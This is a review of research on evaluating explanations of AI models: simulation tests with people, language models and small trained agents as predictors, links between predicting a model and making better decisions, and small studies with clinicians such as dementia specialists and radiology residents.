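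Other results also depend on more than the kind of data. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help, and explanations had no significant effect on their accuracy, trust or understanding. Even faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust. Wang and Yin's forest results were similarly poor, although the data were tabular.

The list of measurements behind a sepsis alert is an attribution for tabular data, so the results on tables most closely match what a nurse would see. Nurses also know what the measurements mean, which should help if Wang and Yin are right about familiarity. But Chromik and colleagues' participants struggled to predict the behavior of a model with only seven features. A patient's record contains many more, and the meaning of one often depends on others.

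## Tests that replace the human predictor with a machine

Testing whether nurses can predict a sepsis model's output would take many nurses, who have little time. Even tests with crowd workers are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a machine as the predictor. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation test in 24,560 configurations with a commercial language model for about $7. The saving is worthwhile only if the same explanations help machines and people.

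### A language model as the participant

ConSim tests concept explanations of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. A concept here is a pattern in the classifier's internal activity, usually described by the five words that activate it most strongly. The test has three phases:

1. **Initial phase.** The language model reads a description of the task. In some versions, it also sees which concepts matter most for each class.
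2. **Learning phase.** It sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. Some versions add the concepts that influenced each output.
3. **Evaluation phase.** It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations of these texts, because they could give away the answers.

The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's outputs. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. The baseline is the same test without the concepts. To rank explanation methods, researchers compare each pair under the same conditions and count how often each method wins.

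Three language models ranked the methods similarly, with the same one first, but Poché and colleagues collected no human predictions and acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently. Explanations produced a clear gain only when the prompt replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, they found no measurable gain, and they suspected that the language model had been ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself.

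### A small model trained for one task

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues describe SimEvals, a method that trains a new predictor for each combination of task and explanation. The researcher first generates examples that contain what a human participant would see, along with the right answer. For forward simulation, each example consists of a case and its explanation, with the model's output as the answer. The researcher then trains a small model, called an agent, on these examples and tests it on new cases. The agent's accuracy measures how much useful information the explanation contains.

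Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results for tabular data. For the other two tasks, they recruited 80 crowd workers each, 20 for each type of information. In the counterfactual task, participants judged whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output. In the other, participants judged whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages.

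The table shows accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for people. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so its workings are directly visible. The agents in the first two tasks had 16 training examples, about as many as the people had.

| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
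| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The explanations that most helped the agents also most helped people, but the agents were much more accurate than people. In the counterfactual task, LIME raised the agent's accuracy by 39 points and people's by 21. Many of the crowd workers learned to use LIME's weights, but others did not. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend SimEvals for choosing which explanations to test on people, and warn that small differences between agents may not appear in people.

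The forward simulation comparison is weaker than it looks because the agents and the students took different tests. The agent saw the explanation of the case it was predicting, so it could score well just by learning to add up LIME's weights. Hase and Bansal's students did not see explanations of the cases they were predicting in forward simulation, and the human figures also include results from the counterfactual test.

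A machine can also learn from an explanation that doesn't help people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' program predicted failures better when it had Grad-CAM maps, but their crowd workers did not. If an agent scores well, the explanation contains useful information, but people may be unable to extract it. A low score is a reason to doubt the explanation, unless the intended users have knowledge that the agent lacks.

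### Carrying simulated findings over to real users

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to predict the results of a human study before running it. Each simulated user was a decision tree at most two questions deep. It was trained on ten examples and given rounded numbers, to imitate the limits of human learning and memory.

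Nofshin and colleagues varied how faithful (closely matching the model's behaviour), sparse (using few features) and robust (changing little between similar cases) feature attributions were. The tasks were forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and checking whether a decision had relied on a forbidden feature. Using a machine in place of people on these tasks, they predicted 17 cases in which one kind of explanation would lead to higher accuracy than another on a given task.

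The researchers then recruited 287 people to treat imaginary aliens, and 156 passed the comprehension checks. Only 7 of the 17 predicted differences held among these participants, but none was significantly reversed. Among the top-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 held.

With only about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed real differences. But it also favoured the simulations by using conditions in which the simulated users had shown clear differences, and by deliberately including test questions that they had answered correctly only with the best explanation. Selecting the top half by score also makes each group more uniform, so differences are easier to detect. A hospital would need an explanation to work for the lower-scoring half of its staff as well.

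The simulations were least successful for forward simulation under time pressure. They represented time pressure by letting the decision tree combine only the two most heavily weighted features. They predicted five differences, including an advantage for sparse explanations, but none held across all participants. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that time pressure affected people more than it affected the simulated users.

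People can predict a model's output correctly without using the explanation. Robust explanations did best when participants performed counterfactual simulation, as the computer simulations had predicted. But some participants who received these explanations ignored them and worked out successful rules from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that the explanations were easy to ignore because they hardly changed from case to case.

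They also warn against carelessly using language models as simulated users, since a language model may remember and apply complicated explanations in ways that people can't. With a decision tree, the assumptions about what people can remember and apply are at least explicit, so researchers can correct them after a small pilot study.

### Language models that bypass the explanation

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues tested the suspicion raised in ConSim. They repeated its procedure with six text datasets and four language models, and added word attributions and written reasons to the concept explanations. Each language model predicted the same classifier outputs from prompts containing different amounts of information. The most basic prompt gave only the task and the class names, and nothing about the classifier's behavior.

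Three of the four language models averaged about 64% to 68% whatever the prompt contained. Concepts generally added one to three points. Attributions significantly improved scores for only one of the three, and written reasons did not significantly improve any of them. The fourth and weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most explanations than without them.

The individual predictions hardly changed either. On average, any two prompts produced the same answer in 77% to 90% of cases, even when one was the most basic prompt. With that prompt, the language models gave the true label for more than 90% of a set of film reviews but matched the classifier on only about half. They were judging the reviews for themselves, much as Yang and colleagues' participants did with photographs. Telling one language model to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered its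 scores.

The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference to the language model's score. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method used words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" to describe a concept that supported "dentist". Another method listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The language model averaged 71.2% with both methods.

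These results could also mean that the explanations had little useful information to add. Poché and colleagues don't claim that the language models never used the explanations, and the gains were clearest on a harder task with similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering, so larger ones might use explanations better. But larger models would probably also get more of the true answers right, which would make the shortcut easier.

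Hiding the class names, as ConSim did, blocks this shortcut but lets an explanation score well by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues created a dummy explanation that did only this, for example by stating that "Class_0" meant "surgeon". It scored 2.2 points above the best real method and 13.8 points above no explanation. With the real names visible, it made almost no difference. Because of this form of label leakage, a large gain with hidden names may show only that the explanation helped the language model decode them.

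Poché and colleagues have no complete remedy, but they recommend adding such a dummy explanation to every test with hidden names to show how much of the gain leakage could produce. They also recommend including extra classifier errors, choosing new or difficult tasks, and reporting effect sizes separately for several capable language models. These steps make the shortcuts easier to detect, but they don't show whether a person would benefit from the explanation.

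### Attributions compared with written reasons

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared attributions and written reasons on the same questions, with language models as the predictors. It used GPT-5-mini as the main predictor and DeepSeek-R1 as a check.

The models to be predicted were three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For 1,204 pairs of questions, the predictor saw one question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer. Hong and Roth turned attributions into sentences so that both kinds of explanation were in words. The gains for one of the models, Llama-3-8B, in percentage points of exactly matching answers, were:

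| Explanation | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +17.9 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word, quoted | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 | −0.1 |

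GPT-5-mini's gains followed the same order for the other two models. Neither attributions nor written reasons were better overall, since a quoted sentence helped more than reasons written after the answer but less than step-by-step reasoning. The gain also depended on the predictor, and the quoted sentence helped GPT-5-mini four times as much as it helped DeepSeek-R1.

Much of the benefit probably came from information about the passage. One model's step-by-step reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other models. Llama's reasoning produced a gain of 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama and an average gain of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two. The published prompts have no field for the passage, although the formal description of the test includes the passage. If GPT-5-mini never saw it, a quoted sentence could have helped just by containing the answer to the next question.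 This would also explain why a fluent paraphrase of the same evidence was so much less useful.

The gain still depended on which sentence was used, with 16.9 points for the most influential one and 4.5 for a random one. Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results match human understanding. In their earlier test with people, GPT-4's explanations raised accuracy by only two points.

### A chest X-ray model in place of a radiologist

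Radiologists' time is scarce, which makes them a natural group to replace with a machine in these tests. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) tested a system that writes a sentence to explain each diagnosis a chest X-ray classifier reports. The system learned the style from as few as five examples per diagnosis, taken from radiologists' reports. CheXagent, a model that can interpret both X-rays and text, replaced the human reader. It labelled a given diagnosis as present or absent, and its answer counted as correct if it matched the classifier's.

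CheXagent matched the classifier 82.5% of the time with the X-ray alone and 88.8% with the X-ray and the explanation, a simulation gain of about six points. With the explanation alone, it reached 90.5%. The X-ray therefore seems to have slightly distracted CheXagent from a text that already revealed the diagnosis. Training encouraged such texts by rewarding explanations from which the classifier's diagnosis could be recovered.

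The baseline is also hard to interpret because the system wrote explanations only for diagnoses that the classifier labeled present or possible. As Rio-Torto and colleagues describe the test, a reader that always answered "present" would apparently have scored close to 100%.

The score also did not clearly separate explanations that reflect the classifier's reasoning from those that merely sound right. Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that systems trained to copy radiologists' explanations produce the second kind. Yet explanations from one such system raised CheXagent's score by five points, nearly as much as WeNLEX's explanations did.

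The score also depends on whether the wording suits CheXagent. One change to the training made the explanations more faithful by several other measures but lowered CheXagent's score, perhaps because the text looked less like its training data. CheXagent also had trouble recognising diagnoses in the plain language of a version trained to write for patients. A patient might well have found that version easier to understand, and a radiologist could probably have followed both versions.

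A high score shows that a machine familiar with radiology can work out the classifier's diagnosis from the explanation. A radiologist using the classifier already sees that diagnosis and needs to know whether it is right. If the classifier reports pneumonia in a healthy lung and the explanation clearly describes pneumonia, CheXagent's matching answer counts as a success, but the same explanation could persuade a radiologist to accept the error. This risk matters here because the classifier got both the diagnosis and the supporting findings right for only 128 of the 1,038 explanations.

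CheXagent's score can't show how a radiologist would weigh the explanation against their own reading of the X-ray. Developers could still use it to discard explanations too vague to identify a diagnosis, then ask radiologists to judge the rest. To find out whether the score ranks the remaining explanations as radiologists would, researchers would need radiologists to make the same predictions on at least a sample of the cases.

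## Whether better prediction goes with better decisions

A person making a decision can already see the model's output and has to judge whether it is right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that a person and an AI could perform best together if the person knew exactly which cases the AI gets right. Someone could predict every output without knowing which ones are correct.

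Participants in a prediction test also have a reason to study the explanation, because they must answer questions about the model, whereas people making a decision can ignore the explanation and either follow the model's advice or rely on their own judgement.

### Plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested nearly the same explanations in a prediction task and a decision task. Crowd workers saw 24 photographs of meals. For each photograph, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate, and it was right 75% of the time.

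In the prediction task, 183 participants saw the meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other participants judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

For half of the meals, participants who received explanations saw four plates that the AI considered similar. Buçinca and colleagues call this an inductive explanation because people have to work out the general pattern themselves. For the other half, participants saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which Buçinca and colleagues call a deductive explanation. Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake by the AI. For example, an ingredient list might include avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

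| | Prediction task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI participants trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Which AI participants preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI went wrong | 40% with similar plates, 41% with ingredients | 63% with similar plates, 48% with ingredients |

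People trusted and preferred one explanation in one task and the other explanation in the other task. Their accuracy did not reverse in this way. They predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, but were better at catching its mistakes when shown similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They conclude that results on prediction tasks may not carry over to real decisions. Their evidence is strong for trust and preference but weaker for accuracy. When the AI was right, participants scored 78% when shown similar plates and 81% when shown ingredients. Since a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, the two explanations differed by only about 1.5 points overall. A researcher who had used the prediction task to choose between them would have found a tie, as in the overall results of the decision task, but would not have learned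 which explanation protected better against errors.

The prediction task was also a poor test of what people had learned from the explanations. It had no group without explanations, so we can't calculate a simulation gain from it. Someone who ignored the explanations and answered according to the true fat content would have matched the AI about 75% of the time, well above the 64% that participants achieved.

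In the decision task, explanations raised accuracy significantly, from 68% to 74%, but participants would have done just as well by accepting every recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the preferences reversed because of mental effort. Participants in the prediction task had to use the explanations, and they preferred the easier kind to ingredient lists, which they found more demanding. In the decision task, participants could avoid the effort by accepting the recommendation, and an elaborate explanation may have made the AI look competent.

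A small follow-up study is consistent with this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, and eight of them preferred similar plates, as participants in the prediction task had. But these people also tended to agree with more of the wrong recommendations when they saw similar plates, which is the opposite of the online result.

### Predicting a price and then estimating it

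The same people did both tasks in a much larger set of experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 crowd workers to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw the weights or did not. The four versions predicted nearly the same prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

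For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But their price estimates were no closer to their model's predictions than those of people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

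The experiment included two unusual apartments to test whether participants would notice a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who could not. Someone who sees the weights can work out exactly how the model reached its price, but they still have to notice that one bedroom with three bathrooms is odd.

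A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave the same results. Later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better when they made their own estimates before seeing the model.

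Participants who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model. Their price estimates were also the least accurate, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison. An explanation that overwhelms people may make them worse at both tasks. However, the two-feature display, which people understood best, did not lead to better decisions than the versions that hid the weights.

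If anything, the procedure should have made a link between the tasks more likely, because participants had to think about the model before every estimate. But the results may not apply to heat maps or written reasons, which only partly explain a complicated model, because the weights described this model completely.

Knowing when a model fails seems more useful for decisions than knowing what it will output. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers gave a combat-game AI deliberate weaknesses. One version stopped fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the weakness were better at choosing when to use the AI. They could also prevent the failure by drawing enemies out of that corner.

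Failure prediction tests knowledge of when a model errs, which also helped the assembly-line workers in Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' experiment. The game result could partly reflect differences between people, since an attentive player may both understand the AI better and play better. The game also used a fixed rule, which is easier to learn than scattered errors.

### Prediction as a minimal requirement

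A prediction test might identify explanations that are unlikely to help, even if good predictions don't guarantee good decisions. In defending their experiment with line plots, Baer and colleagues accept that such tests don't necessarily show how well a person and an AI will perform together. But they call prediction a minimal requirement, and argue that an explanation that can't support it under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

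Their preregistered experiment tested whether more accurate explanations help people predict. Each plot contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among similar random bumps. The highlight showed where to look but did not reveal the class. For about 50 people, the highlight covered exactly the right stretch. For three other groups of about the same size, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

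| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. Participants were significantly less accurate when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test plots correctly, but many others stayed near chance. In the two least correct conditions, nobody got more than 15 right.

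Participants' sense that they understood the AI fell less sharply. With fully correct highlights, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked, and 37% still agreed when the highlights were 55% correct and predictions were close to guessing.

These results support part of the defence. If people can't learn anything about a model from a highlight, they will struggle to use the highlight to judge whether the model reasoned well. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants described only the highlighted areas, not the curve underneath. A hospital should want to know about such confusion before buying a tool with similar displays.

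But an explanation could fail a prediction test and still help an expert. A radiologist who sees a heat map centred on an artefact can reject the model's diagnosis without being able to predict its next output. Baer and colleagues used invented data, so their participants could not apply this kind of subject knowledge. According to theorems by Chen, Feng and colleagues, people need such knowledge to catch errors.

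Explanations can also improve decisions by helping people judge their own ability, a benefit that a test of predicting the model's errors would not measure. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports experiments in which domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Explanations of the AI's general logic gave the experts a more accurate sense of their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively.

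The line-plot experiment can't show how prediction relates to decisions, because its simulated AI was never wrong, so anyone who correctly predicted the AI's answer also had the true answer. The experiment also had no group without highlights, so the near-chance scores at the lower levels could mean either that the highlights were useless or that they distracted people from a pattern they might otherwise have found.

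If an explanation fails a prediction test, that is a good reason to doubt it will help users who know little about the subject. It is weaker evidence against an explanation meant for specialists. Even if an explanation passes, that is only weak evidence that either group will notice the model's mistakes.

### Explanations that people find helpful

People's opinions cannot replace a test of decisions either. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to each judge four right and four wrong answers to questions about short passages of text. Some saw saliency maps computed from a language model, and others saw words that people had highlighted to justify their own answers. Other groups read written explanations, saw only the answer or its source highlighted, or received no explanation. All participants believed that the answers and explanations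 came from an AI.

Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than the machine-made maps, but their accuracy was 72% with human highlights and 81% with integrated gradients, the method they found least helpful. Those who saw the same questions without any explanation scored 79%. None of the differences in accuracy between types of explanation was significant, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to detect the modest effects usual in this field.

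Participants who gave higher ratings of helpfulness tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.26), as did those with greater trust (−0.38). These correlations cover all the answers, but the wrong ones probably account for most of the pattern. Participants judged 95% of the right answers correctly but only 52% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy depended mainly on how many wrong answers they caught.

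Pafla and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation for a wrong answer leads people to accept the answer, while an unconvincing one makes them check the text. The correlation could also exist because trusting people rate explanations generously and check the text less. Half of the answers were wrong, so being suspicious helped people do well on the test.

Newer experiments with language models also show that explanations can persuade people without making them much more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely on an AI's predictions more often, but much of the increase was reliance on wrong predictions. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

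*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received help in stages. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly by themselves, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose at the last stage, but their accuracy did not. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could probably have done much better by following it more often. The explanations did not lead them to follow it more often when it was right.

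Methods that help people predict a model may not improve their real decisions. Of the methods Hase and Bansal tested on tabular data, LIME most clearly improved people's predictions of the model. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases with a model's score. Neither LIME nor two other attribution methods improved the analysts' decisions more than the score alone did. The contrast is suggestive, but the studies used different models and data, and nobody tested whether the analysts could predict the fraud model.

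Chen and Talwalkar also report an experiment on matching documents, a stand-in for assigning scientific papers to reviewers. People who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made worse decisions, though most of them thought the highlights were helpful. Highlights that instead marked similar phrases in the two documents improved decisions. These helped people compare the documents for themselves but didn't explain the model.

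### Warning people about the model's limits

If the user needs to know when a model is wrong, developers could simply describe its weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 members of the public in Britain. Participants evaluated an AI's predictions for 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each prediction came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a saliency map.

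Before they began, some participants received little information about the model, and others saw examples of its confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the model's prediction for the same lesion.

Compared with minimal information, this warning changed how much people trusted individual predictions and how accurate they thought the predictions were. It had no reliable effect on their trust in the whole system once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. The examples alone made little difference, and people's trust did not become better matched to the AI's performance as they saw more cases.

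On average, the set of photographs accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information explained an additional 3% or so. The warning may have had little effect because it described a general weakness and gave no way to tell which of the 15 predictions were wrong.

Participants' ratings of trust were also almost interchangeable with their estimates of accuracy, with correlations of about 0.9. The study therefore shows how information changes people's opinions of a model. It can't show whether the warning would prevent a bad decision, because participants didn't predict the model's outputs or choose whether to follow them.

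### The average effect on decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis to estimate average effects. People who had an AI's advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A standard deviation is the usual spread of scores between participants, so if accuracy typically varies between people by 10 percentage points, adding explanations to the advice would raise it by a little less than one point.

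The true effect may be even smaller, because the estimate was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The average gain was 0.11 with feature attributions, 0.07 with similar examples, and −0.02 with changed versions of a case, but these differences were not significant.

Explanations can help a great deal in some settings even if their average benefit is small, so the average is not a limit on what they can do. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that heat maps reduced domain experts' median error rate in a manufacturing task to a fifth of the rate with an unexplained AI. The practical benefit depends on how common errors were without the heat maps, since a fall from 10% to 2% and one from 1% to 0.2% are both five-fold.

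Haag analysed only decision accuracy and excluded 15 reports in which users predicted what a model would do. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether explanations that improve these predictions more also lead to better decisions.

### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have measured how much each of a range of explanation methods improves people's predictions of a model's output and how much it improves their decisions, and then correlated the two. Buçinca and colleagues compared only two kinds of explanation, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared four presentations of a model. Even with six methods, as many as Colin and colleagues tested on photographs, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

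Suppose the true correlation is 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 29 methods, even if they could measure every gain perfectly. They can't, and errors of measurement make the correlation look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of simulation gains × reliability of decision gains)

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between the methods. If the methods' true effects on decisions have a spread of 0.1 standard deviations, and 100 people use each method, chance accounts for half of the variation in measured decision gains, so their reliability is 0.5. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.35, even if simulation gains were measured perfectly. To detect it, researchers would need about 61 methods and 6,100 people for the decision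 task alone. With 400 people per method, they would need only about 37 methods but nearly 15,000 people.

Few researchers could find that many distinct methods. They could count each combination of a method and a dataset separately, but the correlation might then reflect differences between datasets. For example, explanations from any method might improve both prediction and decisions on an easy dataset.

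A cheaper experiment would take two explanations that differ greatly in simulation gain and randomly assign people to predict the model or make decisions with it. This would test whether a large improvement in prediction comes with better decisions, though only for those two explanations. It would still need many participants, because detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations between two groups takes about 1,900 people in each. The first apartment experiment had about 250 people per group, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.25 standard deviations. The result gives good reason to doubt that easier prediction greatly improves decisions, but the experiment could have missed a benefit as small as the average Haag found.

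## Clinicians as predictors, and experts compared with novices

Most people who have predicted a model's outputs in experiments were crowd workers or students. Clinicians might do better because they know what a memory score or a shadow on a scan means, or worse because they hold firmer views about the right answer and could expect the model to give the same one. Few experiments address this. Two small ones, on dementia and collapsed lungs, asked clinicians to predict a model's outputs directly, and there may be others. Neither of these two had a comparison without explanations, so neither can be used to calculate a simulation gain for clinicians.

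### Dementia specialists

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, recruited 11 experts in Sweden, including geriatricians, neuroradiologists and neuropsychologists. Their model classified people as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. It used 13 features, such as age, gender, memory scores, hippocampal volume and signs of amyloid and tau, two proteins linked to the disease. It was right about 80% of the time.

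The explanations were feature attributions, which scored each feature by how much the probability of the diagnosis changed when that feature was removed. The experts saw the scores for the model's diagnosis as bars, next to bars for the second most likely diagnosis, with a short text.

Each expert first diagnosed five patients from their measurements and, for each one, saw the model's diagnosis and explanation. They then predicted the model's diagnosis for five new patients. They got 35 of 55 predictions right (64%), compared with 33% for guessing among three diagnoses. In the first round, 43 of their own 55 diagnoses were right (78%).

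The experts may have predicted the model's output by making their own diagnosis. In both rounds they did best on patients with Alzheimer's disease and often made mistakes on patients with mild cognitive impairment, whose measurements overlap with those of the other two groups. The model also made most of its mistakes on patients with mild cognitive impairment, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the experts relied on their own diagnosis. But the experts also listed the features they thought the model had used and rated how far they agreed with that reasoning. All the ratings fell between 5 (neutral) and 10 (strong agreement), so no expert attributed reasoning to the model that they disagreed with.

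Tekkesinoglu and Pudas compared the experts' reasons with the attributions for the 35 correct predictions and found that some did not match. For three of the five patients, one or two experts per patient named brain imaging as support for the model's diagnosis, although it had counted against that diagnosis. As with Baer and colleagues' line plots, people could predict the model's output correctly while misunderstanding the reasons for it.

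At least one expert had learned something specific to the model, which gave more weight to age and gender than a specialist would. During the first round, one participant objected, "It is MCI [mild cognitive impairment] because the gender is male?" Another later predicted that the model "may mainly use gender and tau", a reason that someone who was only diagnosing the patient would be unlikely to give.

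Tekkesinoglu and Pudas chose only patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly, so the first round also tested whether the experts would accept a correct diagnosis. Experts made the wrong diagnosis in 12 cases, and in eight of these they then called the model's diagnosis incorrect, despite the explanation. These eight seem to be the only rejections, since 15% of the 55 responses rejected the model's diagnosis. The experts were checking the model's diagnosis against their own, which worked only when their own was right. Nobody saw an explanation of a wrong diagnosis, and Tekkesinoglu and Pudas warn that such explanations might still look rational.

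### Radiology residents

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used chest X-rays to test the same kind of explanations that Yang and colleagues had tested on crowd workers with everyday photographs. Seven radiology residents and one medical student predicted whether a network would report a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. This very small study comes close to testing transfer to a new domain and a new group of users at once.

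Each participant worked through eight X-rays. For each one, they first rated how likely a pneumothorax was, from 0 to 100. They then studied four other X-rays, which were a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. Each of the four came with the network's output, the true diagnosis and a saliency map. A program had selected these examples to help a learner infer the network's output for the original X-ray. Finally, participants saw the saliency map for the original X-ray, predicted the network's output and learned whether they were right.

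The network was wrong on four of the eight X-rays, so a participant who always named the true diagnosis would have scored 50%. On average, participants correctly predicted the network's answer on six X-rays, or 75%, and nobody got fewer than five right. Crowd workers who saw both examples and maps would have scored about 61% on photographs if the model had been wrong on half of them, based on the rates that Yang and colleagues reported.

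Folke and colleagues also checked whether the residents were just repeating their own diagnoses. A statistical model that included the network's actual output explained the residents' predictions clearly better than one that included only their own ratings. So the residents had learned something about the network that differed from their own view of the X-ray.

Much of it probably came directly from the saliency map. The network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a pneumothorax, then labels the X-ray positive if enough pixels have a high probability. The map displayed these probabilities, from black for 0 to white for 1. A bright patch therefore almost revealed that the output was positive, much as LIME's display of class probabilities does, and the feedback could teach participants how bright a patch had to be. Yang and colleagues' crowd workers saw a different kind of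 map, so the 14-point difference can't be attributed to medical training.

The same eight people then judged 16 more X-rays with the network's output visible, and decided whether they would certify the network for similar images. They certified it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This task is closer to what a clinician does with a diagnostic tool, but every trial included at least a saliency map, so there was no comparison without an explanation. A resident can also reject a wrong diagnosis just by reading the X-ray. The participants' own ratings were about 21 points higher when a pneumothorax was present, so they could have caught some errors this way.

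### Clinicians who rate their own understanding

Researchers who study explanations with clinicians usually measure outcomes other than prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. It groups the outcomes into six types: understanding, trust, diagnostic decisions, usefulness, preference and safety. Predicting the model's output is not among them, although some studies tested comprehension with structured tasks. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians.

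Other parts of medicine provide little more evidence. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in the clinic, none of which assessed whether clinicians understood the explanations. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) describes experiments with CORONET, a tool that advises on hospital admission, and acknowledges that CORONET's output does not make the model simulatable. Its designers aimed instead for a display that a clinician could read at a glance.

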